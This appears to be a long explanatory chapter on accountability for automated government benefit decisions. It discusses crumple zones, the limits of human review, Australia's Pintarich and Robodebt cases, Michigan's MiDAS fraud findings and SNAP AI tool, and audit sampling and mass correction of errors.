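Liability is often the simplest part, because the claimant appeals against the agency's decision and doesn't have to sue a caseworker. Exceptions include border police who are personally liable for a wrongful search even when an algorithm flagged the passenger.

It is harder to tell who has the power to prevent an error. A caseworker who signs a decision after 40 seconds without seeing the payslip has very little power to prevent one, but her signature looks the same as that of a colleague who had five minutes and the right documents.

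If nobody has signed to accept responsibility for a system's decisions, everyone involved may have a truthful excuse when one goes wrong. Suppose a model misreads a claimant's blurred photograph. The technical team built what the owner asked for, the owner relied on the vendor's tests, the vendor never promised that the model could read blurred photographs, and the agency head has never heard of the claimant.

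### The moral crumple zone

The caseworker can become a "moral crumple zone", a term from Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) for a person who has limited control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. Even if nobody plans it, this protects the system and the people behind it, just as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of her examples is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve then stuck open and cooling water drained out. The operators thought there was too much water and turned off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

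Two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error. The operators had made it worse. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. Managers had also known about the clogging for weeks and chosen not to shut the reactor down. A presidential commission described systemic problems at the plant, yet its report stated that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident.

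Elish illustrated the idea with well-known accidents, so her work doesn't show how often people take blame for systems they barely control. It also doesn't mean that operators are blameless. If a newspaper reveals 300 wrongful refusals and the agency replies that a caseworker approved every one, outsiders should apply her idea by asking what those caseworkers could see, how long they had, and what happened to the last person who refused to sign.

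### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, goes further and argues that rules requiring a human in the loop help to create this problem. His argument runs as follows:

1. People cannot reliably perform the oversight that policies ask of them.
2. The policies assume that they can.
3. Requiring oversight therefore makes flawed tools seem safe enough to adopt, without making them safe.
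4. It also moves blame from the agency leaders and vendors who chose and built a tool to the staff who operate it.

For the first premise, Green relies on research into automation bias and on evidence that people often override algorithms in the wrong cases.

He supports the second with a survey of 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Few cite evidence that oversight works, and none requires an agency to test people and the algorithm together before deployment.

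Green's best example for the third step is *State v. Loomis*, decided in 2016. The Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, at sentencing. The court knew that critics had found errors and bias in such tools, so it required judges to use their discretion and warned them of the criticisms. It then upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, and judges have no reason to look at one that may not change any. The court pointed to the judge's discretion and so avoided deciding whether the tool was good enough to use.

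Green describes the arrest of an innocent Black man in Detroit after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. All three companies behind the system blamed the way police had used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the force disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Green accepts that the two officers could have investigated more thoroughly. But the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the force's leaders had chosen to use it despite public opposition.

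An agency can also describe the same tool differently to suit the occasion. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for jobseekers as objective and precise, then answered critics by calling it only a "second opinion" that staff had to review.

### Evidence and public approval before adoption

Green wants agencies to justify the whole arrangement in two stages before using it. He doesn't want them to remove the reviewers and let algorithms run alone.

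In the first stage, the agency writes a report on whether it should use the algorithm at all. Some uses should be off limits however accurate the tool is, and Green includes police facial recognition among them. For other uses, the algorithm's role depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm has proved in rigorous, open tests. A trustworthy algorithm can make most decisions that need little discretion, and too much human involvement might make those decisions worse. If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people alone should make it. In the mixed cases, people should decide by default, with help from the algorithm only if research shows a benefit.

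If people and the algorithm will work together, the agency also has to show that this improves decisions. Green suggests laboratory experiments with members of the public, which are quick and cheap, followed by experiments with the staff who would use the tool. The agency should also plan how to monitor how staff use the tool after launch.

In the second stage, the agency publishes the report and can't use the algorithm until the public or an elected body has reviewed and approved it. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to get the city council's approval for surveillance technology. For US state and federal agencies, he suggests adapting the process for making regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and has to respond to them.

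For the rent scheme, a well-tested system could compare a claimant's income with a fixed limit, because that needs little discretion. Deciding whether a tenant made reasonable efforts to pay her rent needs much more discretion, and adding a reviewer wouldn't make the system suitable for it.

### Objections to Green

The evidence on reviewers is more mixed than Green's first premise suggests. Hotline workers in Allegheny County resisted many faulty scores, as Green acknowledges. In later meta-analyses, people with AI did better on average than people alone. But the results vary so much that an agency can't assume its own reviewers will catch errors, and Green's demand for evidence about the particular system still holds.

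Better design could also help. Green agrees that some improvement is likely, for instance if reviewers make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's. He doubts that better design would be enough, because training reduces automation bias without eliminating it, and because judging a prediction is harder than making one. His doubt applies less to the rent claim, where a caseworker can check the payslip, than to predictions of crime. Green's other complaint would hold even if a reviewer corrected every mistaken output, because her work would help its leaders defend a tool that the agency should never have adopted.

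Some official thinking has changed since 2022. In a checklist, the European Data Protection Supervisor now suggests planting errors to test reviewers, and US personnel officials warn agencies not to count a nominal review step. That weakens the second premise, but the checklist is voluntary, and the EU's AI Act doesn't require a benefits office to measure how many errors its caseworkers catch.

Public approval could become another rubber stamp rather than a remedy, because councillors would be reading a report by the agency that wants the tool, and few of them could check the agency's experiments. Green admits that getting robust public participation is an open challenge. Approval can also go out of date, because a test in the month before launch wouldn't detect a later decline in how well people catch the tool's errors. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even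 With Humans in the Loop*, reports from his own research that people relied more over time on systems that gave them direct answers, and then became worse at spotting even obvious errors.

The first stage is still useful, because an agency benefits from testing its reviewers whether or not a council reads the results. Green's argument is most convincing about who should have to prove that oversight works and who should answer when it doesn't, and less convincing as a general claim about what people can do.

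### Whether a machine can exercise an official's power

Laws usually give a power to a minister, a commissioner or another named official, who can delegate it to staff. The legal position is less clear when a computer produces the result and no official has made up their mind. An Australian tax case shows how much this can matter.

Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest. In November 2014 his accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. An official with the authority to cancel it discussed the debt with them, then typed some details into a computer template for bulk letters. The official didn't read the resulting letter before it went out on 8 December. In it, the tax office agreed to accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43, "inclusive of" interest. Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid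 on time. The office later told him that he still owed interest and that the letter had been a mistake.

In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three judges agreed that the letter naturally read as saying the payment would settle the whole debt, but Pintarich lost two to one. The majority held that a decision to cancel the interest required an official to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it outwardly. The official had never reached a conclusion about the interest, so nobody had decided to cancel it, despite what the letter said. The majority accepted that this might seem unfair but thought such cases would be rare.

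Justice Kerr dissented, writing that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static" now that machines make decisions without human thought. He would have asked whether the official was acting within the agency's normal practices and whether the outside world would understand the result as a decision. Otherwise, an agency could disown its letters by pointing to what an employee had privately thought. He also doubted that such cases would stay rare as agencies automated more of their work.

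The Tax Institute (2018) reported that the High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018 because it had too little prospect of success. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, thought the case raised the question of whether traditional doctrines still suit the digital age.

The official in this case was nominally a human in the loop, since he chose the template and had the letter sent. The ruling doesn't rule out valid decisions by computers. The majority accepted that their test might not fit every legal question, so a claimant may still be able to challenge an automated refusal as a decision. But if a system grants a claim that no official considered, and no statute covers the system, the agency might later argue that it never granted anything.

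Parliaments can remove this doubt by stating in law that a computer's decision counts as an official's. Justice Kerr cited section 66 of Australia's Business Names Registration Act 2011 as an example. In its *Instructor Guidance Note* (March 2026), the Office of Parliamentary Counsel told Australian agencies that a system needs express legislative authority to make administrative decisions under legislation. The law should also specify, by title, who bears ultimate responsibility and is treated as having made each decision. This is usually a minister, the head of the department or, if the agency is a separate legal entity, the agency itself.

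The Office of Parliamentary Counsel warns that parliamentary committees will look closely at any automation of judgements, such as whether somebody is a "fit and proper person" or has made reasonable efforts. An official exercising a discretion must consider the individual case, so a program that applies the same fixed criteria to everyone may unlawfully restrict that discretion.

Australia's disability insurance scheme is a recent example. *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, 2026) describes a bill that lets the agency running the scheme use computers for administrative tasks such as processing claims and payments. The agency's chief executive must publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start. Parliament passed the bill on 19 August, according to the NDIS Commission's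 *Parliament passed NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act 2026* (2026).

These statutes establish who is legally responsible, but they don't give that person practical control. A department head may be the legal author of two million decisions a year without seeing any of them. A computer with full authority to decide can still apply the wrong rule, as happened in Robodebt.

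### Robodebt

Australia pays many benefits fortnightly, and recipients report what they earned each fortnight. The welfare department had long compared these reports with annual income figures from the tax office. When the two didn't match, compliance officers investigated the cases that seemed most likely to involve overpayment. They contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked employers for payslips. This was slow, and officers handled about 20,000 cases a year.

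Robodebt removed most of that work. The department sent people letters asking them to explain the difference, usually online. If they didn't reply, or no longer had payslips from several years earlier, the system divided their annual income evenly across the fortnights they had worked, or across the whole year if the tax data gave no shorter period. It then calculated a debt from the average. At its height the scheme started about 20,000 cases a week. Staff often reviewed the debt notices only nominally.

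Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. She correctly reported no income in those 13 fortnights. Her income averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the year, so the system would calculate that she had A$13,000 of unreported earnings while on benefits.

The legal flaw was in this calculation, not in the use of a computer, which social security law already allowed the department to use for making decisions. The law based entitlement on what a person actually earned in each fortnight, and an annual average doesn't show that for anyone whose income varies. The department was therefore claiming debts without evidence that they existed, and leaving recipients to disprove them. In November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated this way was invalid.

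At least 450,000 people were wrongly told they owed money, according to *Push for path to appeal computer-determined health care* (2026). When the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of that.

In July 2023 a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It mainly criticised ministers and senior officials, not the staff who processed the debts. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging would not be consistent with the law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 didn't mention averaging and indicated that no new legislation was needed.

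The Commission found that Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he didn't ask why the legal advice had changed. Morrison rejected the finding. The Commission also found that Kathryn Campbell, who headed the department that ran the scheme, knew the proposal was misleading and chose to stay silent. In a sealed chapter, the Commission referred some people for possible civil or criminal action.

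Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned senior officials in 2017 that the scheme was producing false debts. She couldn't stop it, and the people who could did not act on her warning. A more conscientious reviewer on each case would have helped some recipients, but the method would still have been unlawful.

iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported that the government accepted all 56 of the Commission's recommendations, some only in principle. They included a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit those decisions. In September 2026 the framework still didn't exist, according to Kate Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill to create one. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026) describes the bill's main requirements as transparency, human oversight and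 rights of review. The government is unlikely to support the bill because the Attorney-General is developing the government's own framework.

The new disability law does deal with debts in that scheme. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026), the agency must tell a participant that a debt exists and why, allow 28 days for a response, and then explain how and why it decided to recover the money. Requiring reasons should make a baseless debt easier to spot. The chance to respond is a weaker protection, since Robodebt's recipients could respond too, and the system treated their silence as proof that they owed the money.

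### Dividing the duties

An agency can avoid both the crumple zone and the unowned error by giving each person responsibility only for what they have the power to control. For the rent system, the duties could look like this:

| Role | Answers for | Power the role needs | Records to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agency head** | Using the system at all, its legal basis, and enough staff to oversee it | To refuse, fund or end the project | Legal advice, the evidence for approval, staffing decisions and warnings received |
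| **Accountable owner** | How the system performs, and explaining its results to claimants | To suspend it, change its limits and correct past cases | Error thresholds, audit results, complaints, and each decision to give the system more autonomy |
| **Reviewer** | Her own check of each case | To see the evidence, reject the draft and halt similar cases | The documents she opened, her decision and a short reason |
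| **Technical team** | Testing, settings, access limits and logs | To block an update or restore the previous version | Test results, model version and settings, changes, and a log of the system's actions |
| **Vendor** | Faults in its product, accurate claims about it, and notice of changes | To fix the product and warn its customers | Version history, known faults, its own test results and incident reports |

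Suppose the system starts treating monthly pay as weekly pay, and caseworkers approve 300 wrongful refusals before anyone notices. The records show that the errors began on the day the vendor updated its model. If the vendor gave no notice of the update, it answers for that. If it gave notice, the technical team has to explain why it didn't rerun its tests. The owner should explain why nobody investigated when refusals doubled. The reviewers answer for their checks if they had the payslips on screen and ten minutes for each case. If they had only 40 seconds because the agency head had cut the team from twelve people to three, the agency head bears most of the responsibility for the failed review.

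If the system had refused these claims by itself, the reviewer's row would be empty, and nobody should later enter the name of whoever was on shift. The reviewer's duties would pass to the owner, who accepted the risk of running the system without one. A supervisor watching the daily totals would be accountable for responding to an alert, but not for a single misread payslip that she had no way to see.

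The owner alone should explain the error to the claimant, whatever the inquiry finds. The claimant needs to know that the system misread her payslip, what the agency will pay her and when. She shouldn't have to work out whether the vendor or the technical team was at fault. The owner can explain this only if the others involved are obliged to supply the facts, so the agency should write that duty into job descriptions and the vendor's contract.

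### What the vendor should answer for

A claimant normally has no contract with the vendor, and a refund to the agency for poor service doesn't compensate her. The agency should therefore correct her case first and recover the cost from the vendor later, if the contract allows. To make that possible, the contract should specify an error rate, measured on the agency's own cases, and a remedy that covers the cost of finding and correcting the affected claims. It should also give the agency access to the logs and require the vendor to help with investigations and appeals, including after the contract ends.

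Officials should be wary of a clause that requires the agency to have a person check every output. The vendor can use it to blame the agency for any error that gets through, as the companies did in Detroit, even though the clause sounds like a safeguard. Before signing, the agency should ask how long a proper check takes and how many errors reviewers caught in the vendor's trials. If a check takes ten minutes and the sales presentation assumed one, the agency can't get the promised savings without skipping or rushing checks that the contract requires.

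The vendor shouldn't answer for everything, though. It can't control whether the agency uses its tool on the wrong kind of claim, ignores its warnings or hides the payslip from reviewers. A vendor's warranty couldn't have prevented Robodebt either, because the software did what the government wanted.

### Which records to keep

Each of these people can explain what happened only if the evidence still exists. In August 2026 the US archives agency told federal agencies how the law on government records applies to AI, in the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026). Using an AI platform doesn't by itself create a federal record. What matters is how the agency uses the material, for example whether staff rely on it in a decision, share it or save it in an agency system. For a federal agency's rent system, that might mean:

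| Material | Likely to be a federal record? |
|---|---|
| A draft refusal saved in the case file and used by the caseworker | Yes |
| A caseworker's question to the AI that she never used or shared | No |
| A log of the system's actions that nobody has used | Not merely because the agency kept it |
| The same log after investigators capture and use it | Yes |
| The contract and other procurement papers | Yes |
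| Code that a contractor wrote for the agency | Yes |
| An unmodified commercial model | No |

An agency needs an approved schedule before it can destroy a federal record, but some schedules let it do so quickly. It can destroy a "transitory" record, one needed for less than 180 days and not for legal or financial obligations, as soon as the record is no longer useful. It can destroy an "intermediary" record once staff have used it to create a later one.

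An AI's draft refusal could count as an intermediary record, because the caseworker turns it into the final letter. If the agency deletes the draft, nobody can tell whether she changed anything, and the agency can't calculate how often caseworkers override the AI. The commercial model isn't a federal record, so the agency may have no copy of the version that misread the payslip, and the vendor may have withdrawn it. The log should at least identify the version and its settings, and the contract should require the vendor to keep old versions available for testing where possible.

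The National Archives addressed only records law, not AI governance, so an agency that keeps the legal minimum may be unable to investigate its own errors. But the Archives told agencies to treat material as a federal record if they need it for legal or business purposes. So before launch, the accountable owner can decide in writing that the agency needs, for appeals and audits, the drafts, the figures the system read and the action logs, and set how long to keep them.

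An agency should keep its system's logs for at least as long as anyone can appeal or the agency can demand money back. Under Australia's new disability law, participants must keep records of support payments for three years and providers for seven. If an agency expects a claimant to produce a payslip from three years ago, it should still have the log showing how its system read that payslip.

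## Finding and correcting errors after they take effect

Some wrong decisions take effect under either delivery model, and the agency then has to find the people affected and remedy the errors. The best way to find those people depends on whether the errors have a common cause.

### Scattered errors and repeated errors

Suppose an agency decides 500 claims every day and gets 4% of them wrong. That makes 20 wrong outcomes a day. If nobody notices for 30 days, the total is 600:

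wrong outcomes = cases per day × error rate × days until someone stops the errors

When 25 caseworkers each decide 20 claims a day, they tend to make different mistakes. One misreads a payslip, and another forgets to count a child. These mistakes surface one by one, often because a claimant complains, and correcting one helps only that claimant. If a single system decides all 500 claims and misreads a particular payslip layout, it is likely to keep misreading it until someone notices.

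Repeated errors are easier to correct once the agency knows the cause, because it can search its records for every claim with that layout. It might have to reread all 15,000 files to find 600 unrelated mistakes. Fast detection is therefore especially valuable with an autonomous system. If the agency had found the fault after three days, only 60 claims would have gone wrong.

The difference between human and machine errors isn't absolute. Generative AI can give different answers to the same question, as New York City's chatbot did, so some of its errors are scattered too. Caseworkers who follow the same bad rule will all make the same mistake, as staff in Michigan did along with the automated system they worked with.

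### How MiDAS found people guilty of fraud

After the 2008 financial crisis, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency owed the federal government billions of dollars, and auditors thought it might have overlooked millions in overpaid benefits. Carr writes in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that the agency commissioned the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) partly to reduce fraud and raise revenue. MiDAS opened to claimants in October 2013.

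A 2020 ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, describes how it worked:

1. MiDAS compared the wages employers reported with what claimants had claimed. If it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire.
2. A claimant had 10 days to reply online or 14 days on paper. If she didn't reply in time, MiDAS recorded that she had intentionally misled the agency.
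3. If she did reply, certain multiple-choice answers also led to a finding of fraud, even if she indicated that she hadn't meant to give false information.
4. MiDAS then sent notices demanding the overpaid benefits and a penalty of up to four times that amount.
5. If she didn't appeal within 30 days, it demanded payment, and if she didn't pay, it had her tax refunds intercepted. The agency could then take money from her wages.

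The court called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The system followed fixed rules, known as logic trees, which the agency wrote and a contractor coded. None of these rules could establish whether a person had lied, which is the difference between fraud and a mistake.

A missing reply was weak evidence of fraud, because many people did not know the agency had asked them anything. MiDAS examined claims from the previous six years, so it questioned people who had long since stopped receiving benefits. Another ruling in the same litigation, *Cahoo v. SAS Inst*, describes questionnaires that the system never sent and others it posted to dormant online accounts.

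Some of the discrepancies weren't real either. Employers often reported wages for a whole quarter, and the agency spread them evenly across the weeks, much as Robodebt did with annual income. One claimant's notice listed wages of exactly $733.45 for every week from early April to late June 2014. MiDAS charged her $4,706 in overpaid benefits and a penalty of $18,824. (She later admitted fraud while settling the debt in bankruptcy, so her case illustrates the calculation but doesn't prove that she was innocent.)

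MiDAS also lacked documents that claimants had already sent. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a 2017 report from the Detroit Free Press, describes a landscaping worker who truthfully told the agency that he had quit his job. The agency refused him benefits for that reason, and MiDAS then found that he had committed fraud. Faxed forms went into a separate filing system that MiDAS couldn't read. State officials would neither confirm nor deny a problem importing older records.

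### The delay in stopping it

On 29 April 2014, an administrative law judge overturned the finding against the landscaping worker, blaming "a glitch in the agency's new MiDAS system". Other judges made similar rulings that summer. The agency kept issuing automated fraud findings until 7 August 2015, more than 15 months after the April ruling.

By then, MiDAS had been issuing findings for 675 days. The April ruling, in which a judge identified the system as the cause, came after the first 210. If MiDAS issued findings at a steady pace, about 69% of them came after the ruling.

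Another sign was the backlog of appeals, which peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17 (2016). The state's auditor general later found that judges affirmed only 8% of the computer-made fraud findings that people appealed, dismissed 64% and sent 22% back to the agency for review, the Associated Press (2017) reported.

Each ruling corrected one claimant's case. Someone at the agency needed to read the rulings together to discover that thousands of others had the same problem, and needed the authority to stop the system.

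### What the reviews found

In August 2017 Michigan finished reviewing 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results. The table's last column and last row are calculated from those results.

| How the agency originally decided the case | Cases | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
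|---|---|---|---|
| By computer | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| **All** | **62,784** | **70%** | **44,100** |

Accounts of MiDAS usually quote a higher error rate of 93%. That figure comes from an earlier review of 22,427 cases decided by computer, in which the agency overturned 20,965 findings and upheld 1,462. Michigan Public's *State review* reported that MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases in all, so the 93% covered fewer than half of them. If those cases were also part of the 40,195 in the final review, the reversal rate for the rest was about 74%. (Later accounts sometimes credit the auditor general with the first review, but FOX 17 (2016) reported that the unemployment agency did it.)

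Both percentages cover only MiDAS's fraud findings, and they don't mean that 85% or 93% of the people had been entitled to all their benefits. In most of the reversals in the final review, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud. They might still owe that money, but not a penalty several times as large.

### Why the comparison isn't an experiment

The agency reversed findings made by computer alone almost twice as often as those that had gone to an investigator. This is what we would expect if investigators prevented some errors, but it doesn't prove that they did.

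The cases were not assigned to investigators at random. If investigators got the cases with the strongest evidence, fewer of those findings would have been wrong from the start, and the reversal rate could have been 44% even if investigators had approved every accusation unread. If they got the hardest cases, the comparison would understate how much they helped.

The review also covered only cases that ended in a fraud penalty, so its figures leave out cases where an investigator caught an error and cleared the claimant. The 44% is therefore the error rate among findings that investigators let stand, not among all their decisions.

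It is unclear how much some of the staff decided. In the court case, an agency witness testified that an examiner had made the fraud findings against one woman. But in her file, the changes from pending to decided to closed were marked "batch", the label for automated steps, and happened within seconds of each other, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. Staff who did make findings could apply the same logic trees as the computer.

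Staff involvement often failed to prevent wrong findings because staff who followed their instructions had no reason to question the policy of averaging wages over a quarter. By May 2017, the agency had reviewed 14,454 cases with some staff involvement and reversed 6,872. In 72% of these reversals, the original finding rested on averaged wages, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). All other reasons together accounted for about 1,900 reversals, or 13% of the cases reviewed.

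The investigators probably helped, but they missed 9,900 wrong findings. A reviewer can correct a system's mistake in applying a rule. If the rule itself is wrong, someone with the power to change it has to look at the results.

### Michigan's AI case reader for food benefits

Another Michigan agency, the Department of Health and Human Services, now uses AI to look for errors in SNAP food benefits. Michigan Advance's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) reports that the tool, which runs on Google's Vertex AI platform, reads case files and flags discrepancies. The department's chief operating officer, David Knezek, told state senators in March that the tool would let the department scan every case before paying. Staff could manually review only a relatively small number.

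| | MiDAS, 2013 to 2015 | AI case reader, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Technology** | Fixed rules | Generative AI and machine-learning platform |
| **Output** | A finding of fraud and a penalty | A flag on a possible discrepancy |
| **Who decides** | The system, or staff who could use the same rules | Eligibility staff |
| **Timing** | Sometimes years after the payment | Before the payment |

The newer technology therefore has the more limited role. A false flag takes up some of a caseworker's time if she checks it properly, while a false finding by MiDAS could lead to the seizure of a tax refund. But this protection disappears if caseworkers accept flags without checking them. A key question for Michele Gilman, a law professor at the University of Baltimore, was how well the department had tested the tool.

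The department has a financial reason to prefer wrongful refusals to payment errors. Michigan's SNAP payment error rate rose from 9.53% in fiscal year 2024 to 9.89% in 2025, and the state could face a bill of around $300 million (McClallen, 2026, *Michigan spends $37.5M to lower SNAP payment error rate*). The federal error rate doesn't count eligible people whom a state rejects. If false flags led caseworkers to reject more eligible applicants, the rate could fall while the service got worse. The department should therefore audit refusals itself and publish the results.

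Knezek also said that the tool helps target the cases "most likely for fraud". But Blake points out in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* that SNAP payment errors are largely unintentional and include underpayments. MiDAS treated discrepancies as evidence of fraud, and a caseworker who assumes every flag means fraud could make the same mistake.

### Audit samples

To find errors that nobody has reported, an agency needs an audit sample, which experienced staff decide afresh without seeing the first answer.

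If auditors find no errors in n cases, the agency can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/n.

| Cases checked with no errors | True error rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

The rule follows from the chance that n random cases are all correct, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if the true error rate is p. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n and keeps falling as p rises.

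A supervisor who checks 50 cases a month and finds nothing wrong can't rule out the 4% error rate in the earlier example. At that rate, a sample of 50 has a 13% chance of containing no errors. She would need to check about 75 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error.

The 3/n rule applies only if the auditors find no errors. Four errors in 100 cases suggest a rate of 4%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 10%. The rule also assumes that auditors recognise every error in their sample. If they recognise only 80% of errors and find none in 300 cases, the upper limit on the error rate is about 1.25%, not 1%.

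An agency should sample refusals separately. If it refuses one claim in five, a random sample of 300 claims will include only about 60 refusals. Even if all 60 are correct, as many as 5% of all refusals could be wrong. To show that the error rate is below 1%, auditors would have to check about 300 refusals and find no errors.

When an agency audits cases matters as much as how many it audits. Suppose the agency with 500 cases a day can audit 300 a month. If it checks them all on the last day, a fault that began on the first day will have caused 600 wrong outcomes. If auditors check ten cases a day instead, they have about a one in three chance each day of finding an error. On average, they would find the first error after about three days and 60 wrong outcomes, and they would almost certainly find one within eight days. They would then need time to identify the cause, but the same number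 of audits would have prevented most of the harm.

Random samples often miss rare faults. A fault that affects one case in 1,000 would harm about 15 people a month in this example, and a monthly sample of 300 would miss it about three times in four. Complaints and appeals can help find these faults, because the people affected know that something is wrong.

### Complaints and appeals

The number of appeals is a poor measure of accuracy, because people may not appeal a finding even when it is wrong. In Michigan, 4,955 fraud cases were resolved through appeals, while nobody appealed another 62,784, about 93% of the combined total. When the state reviewed the unappealed cases, it reversed 70% of them.

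Many people learned of the finding only after the deadline to appeal had passed, so they didn't appeal. One found out when the tax authorities took her refund. The notices also left out the fact that people could appeal late if they had a good reason.

The right to appeal protects people less if using it is so hard that even those who know about a mistake may give up. *'I just wanted to give up'* (Pradhan, Liss and Wells, 2026) describes a Michigan woman whom the state denied Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, because of an error in its benefits system. She was a former bank manager who was comfortable with technology, but she had to push back for months to get the decision reversed, and she wanted to give up several times.

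The outcomes of appeals are more useful than their number. If judges affirm only 8% of an agency's findings, that is a strong warning, even if few people appeal. The agency can't assume the same percentage applies to unappealed cases, because people with good evidence may be more likely to appeal. But it can immediately check a random sample of those cases for the same problem.

Staff should record the cause of every successful complaint or appeal, not just its result. The agency can use an entry such as "system read monthly pay as weekly" to search for other affected claimants, which it can't do with "claim allowed" alone. Two complaints with the same cause should be enough to start a search. The agency should also record informal corrections, because a caseworker who fixes ten identical mistakes may be the only person who knows about the fault.

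### Finding every case with the same fault

An agency that finds one wrong decision should first ask whether the cause could have affected anyone else. If a caseworker typed the wrong date, the agency can correct that decision and perhaps check some of the caseworker's other cases. If the cause was a rule, a software update or a missing data source, the agency should search for everyone affected.

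The agency should search for affected cases by the cause of the error rather than by its result. Suppose the rent system misreads monthly payslips from one payroll company. If the agency searches only for refusals, it will miss people who received too little. It should find every claim with that kind of payslip since the fault began, including closed cases and those a caseworker approved.

Michigan initially concentrated on cases that MiDAS had decided alone. In January 2017 it announced a review of the remaining cases, in which staff had some involvement, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). If it had assumed that staff involvement made those findings reliable, about 9,900 wrong findings would have remained.

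Before relying on the search, the agency should confirm that it finds all the cases already known to be wrong, and auditors should check a random sample of the cases it left out. Suppose the search finds 600 of the 15,000 claims from the past month, and auditors find no similar errors in a random sample of 300 from the other 14,400. By the 3/n rule, up to 1% of those 14,400 claims, or about 144, could still contain the error. If the harm is severe, the agency should check more of the claims the search left out.

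Records may be missing by the time someone reviews a decision. Michigan's hearing office returned one appeal because the agency couldn't re-create the decision from its previous computer system. An agency that can't produce the evidence for a debt shouldn't make the claimant disprove it. Michigan eventually adopted this approach for findings based on averaged wages, reversing them unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown.

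### Correcting cases one by one or all at once

Mass correction works best when the agency can calculate the right answer from information it already has. If the system used last year's rent limit, for example, staff can recalculate every affected claim, check a sample of the results and pay the difference. Decisions that depend on judgement, such as whether a person intended to commit fraud, normally need individual review.

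But individual review can leave people with a wrongful finding for a long time. Michigan finished its review two years after it switched off the automated findings. A random sample of 300 computer-made findings would almost certainly have given a reversal rate within about four percentage points of 85%. At half an hour a case, reviewing the sample would have taken 150 hours.

With that result, the state could have cancelled all the computer-made fraud findings at once and reopened individual cases only where it had evidence of intent. This would have temporarily cleared people in about 6,000 cases that the review later upheld, but ended about 34,000 wrongful findings much sooner. The state could still have assessed separately whether each person had been overpaid, so it would not have had to write off the overpayments.

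This approach would be harder to justify if only 5% of the sampled findings had been wrong. The agency would then do better to suspend the penalties while it looked for the faulty findings. In either case, it should decide how to treat the whole group before asking thousands of people to prove their innocence.

### Pausing collection

An agency should pause collection as soon as it suspects a shared fault. A pause delays some income, but it prevents the agency from taking money it may have to return.

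Grant Bauserman's case shows what can happen without one. In December 2014 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency told him he owed $19,910. He appealed on time, but the agency took his tax refund the following June anyway. In September 2015 it declared its findings "null and void" and later returned the money, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022).

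The controls described earlier can stop new decisions, but they don't automatically stop the collection of debts from past ones. MiDAS moved cases from a fraud finding to a demand letter and then to the seizure of tax refunds. An agency has to pause each of these steps, along with interest, wage deductions and any work by outside debt collectors.

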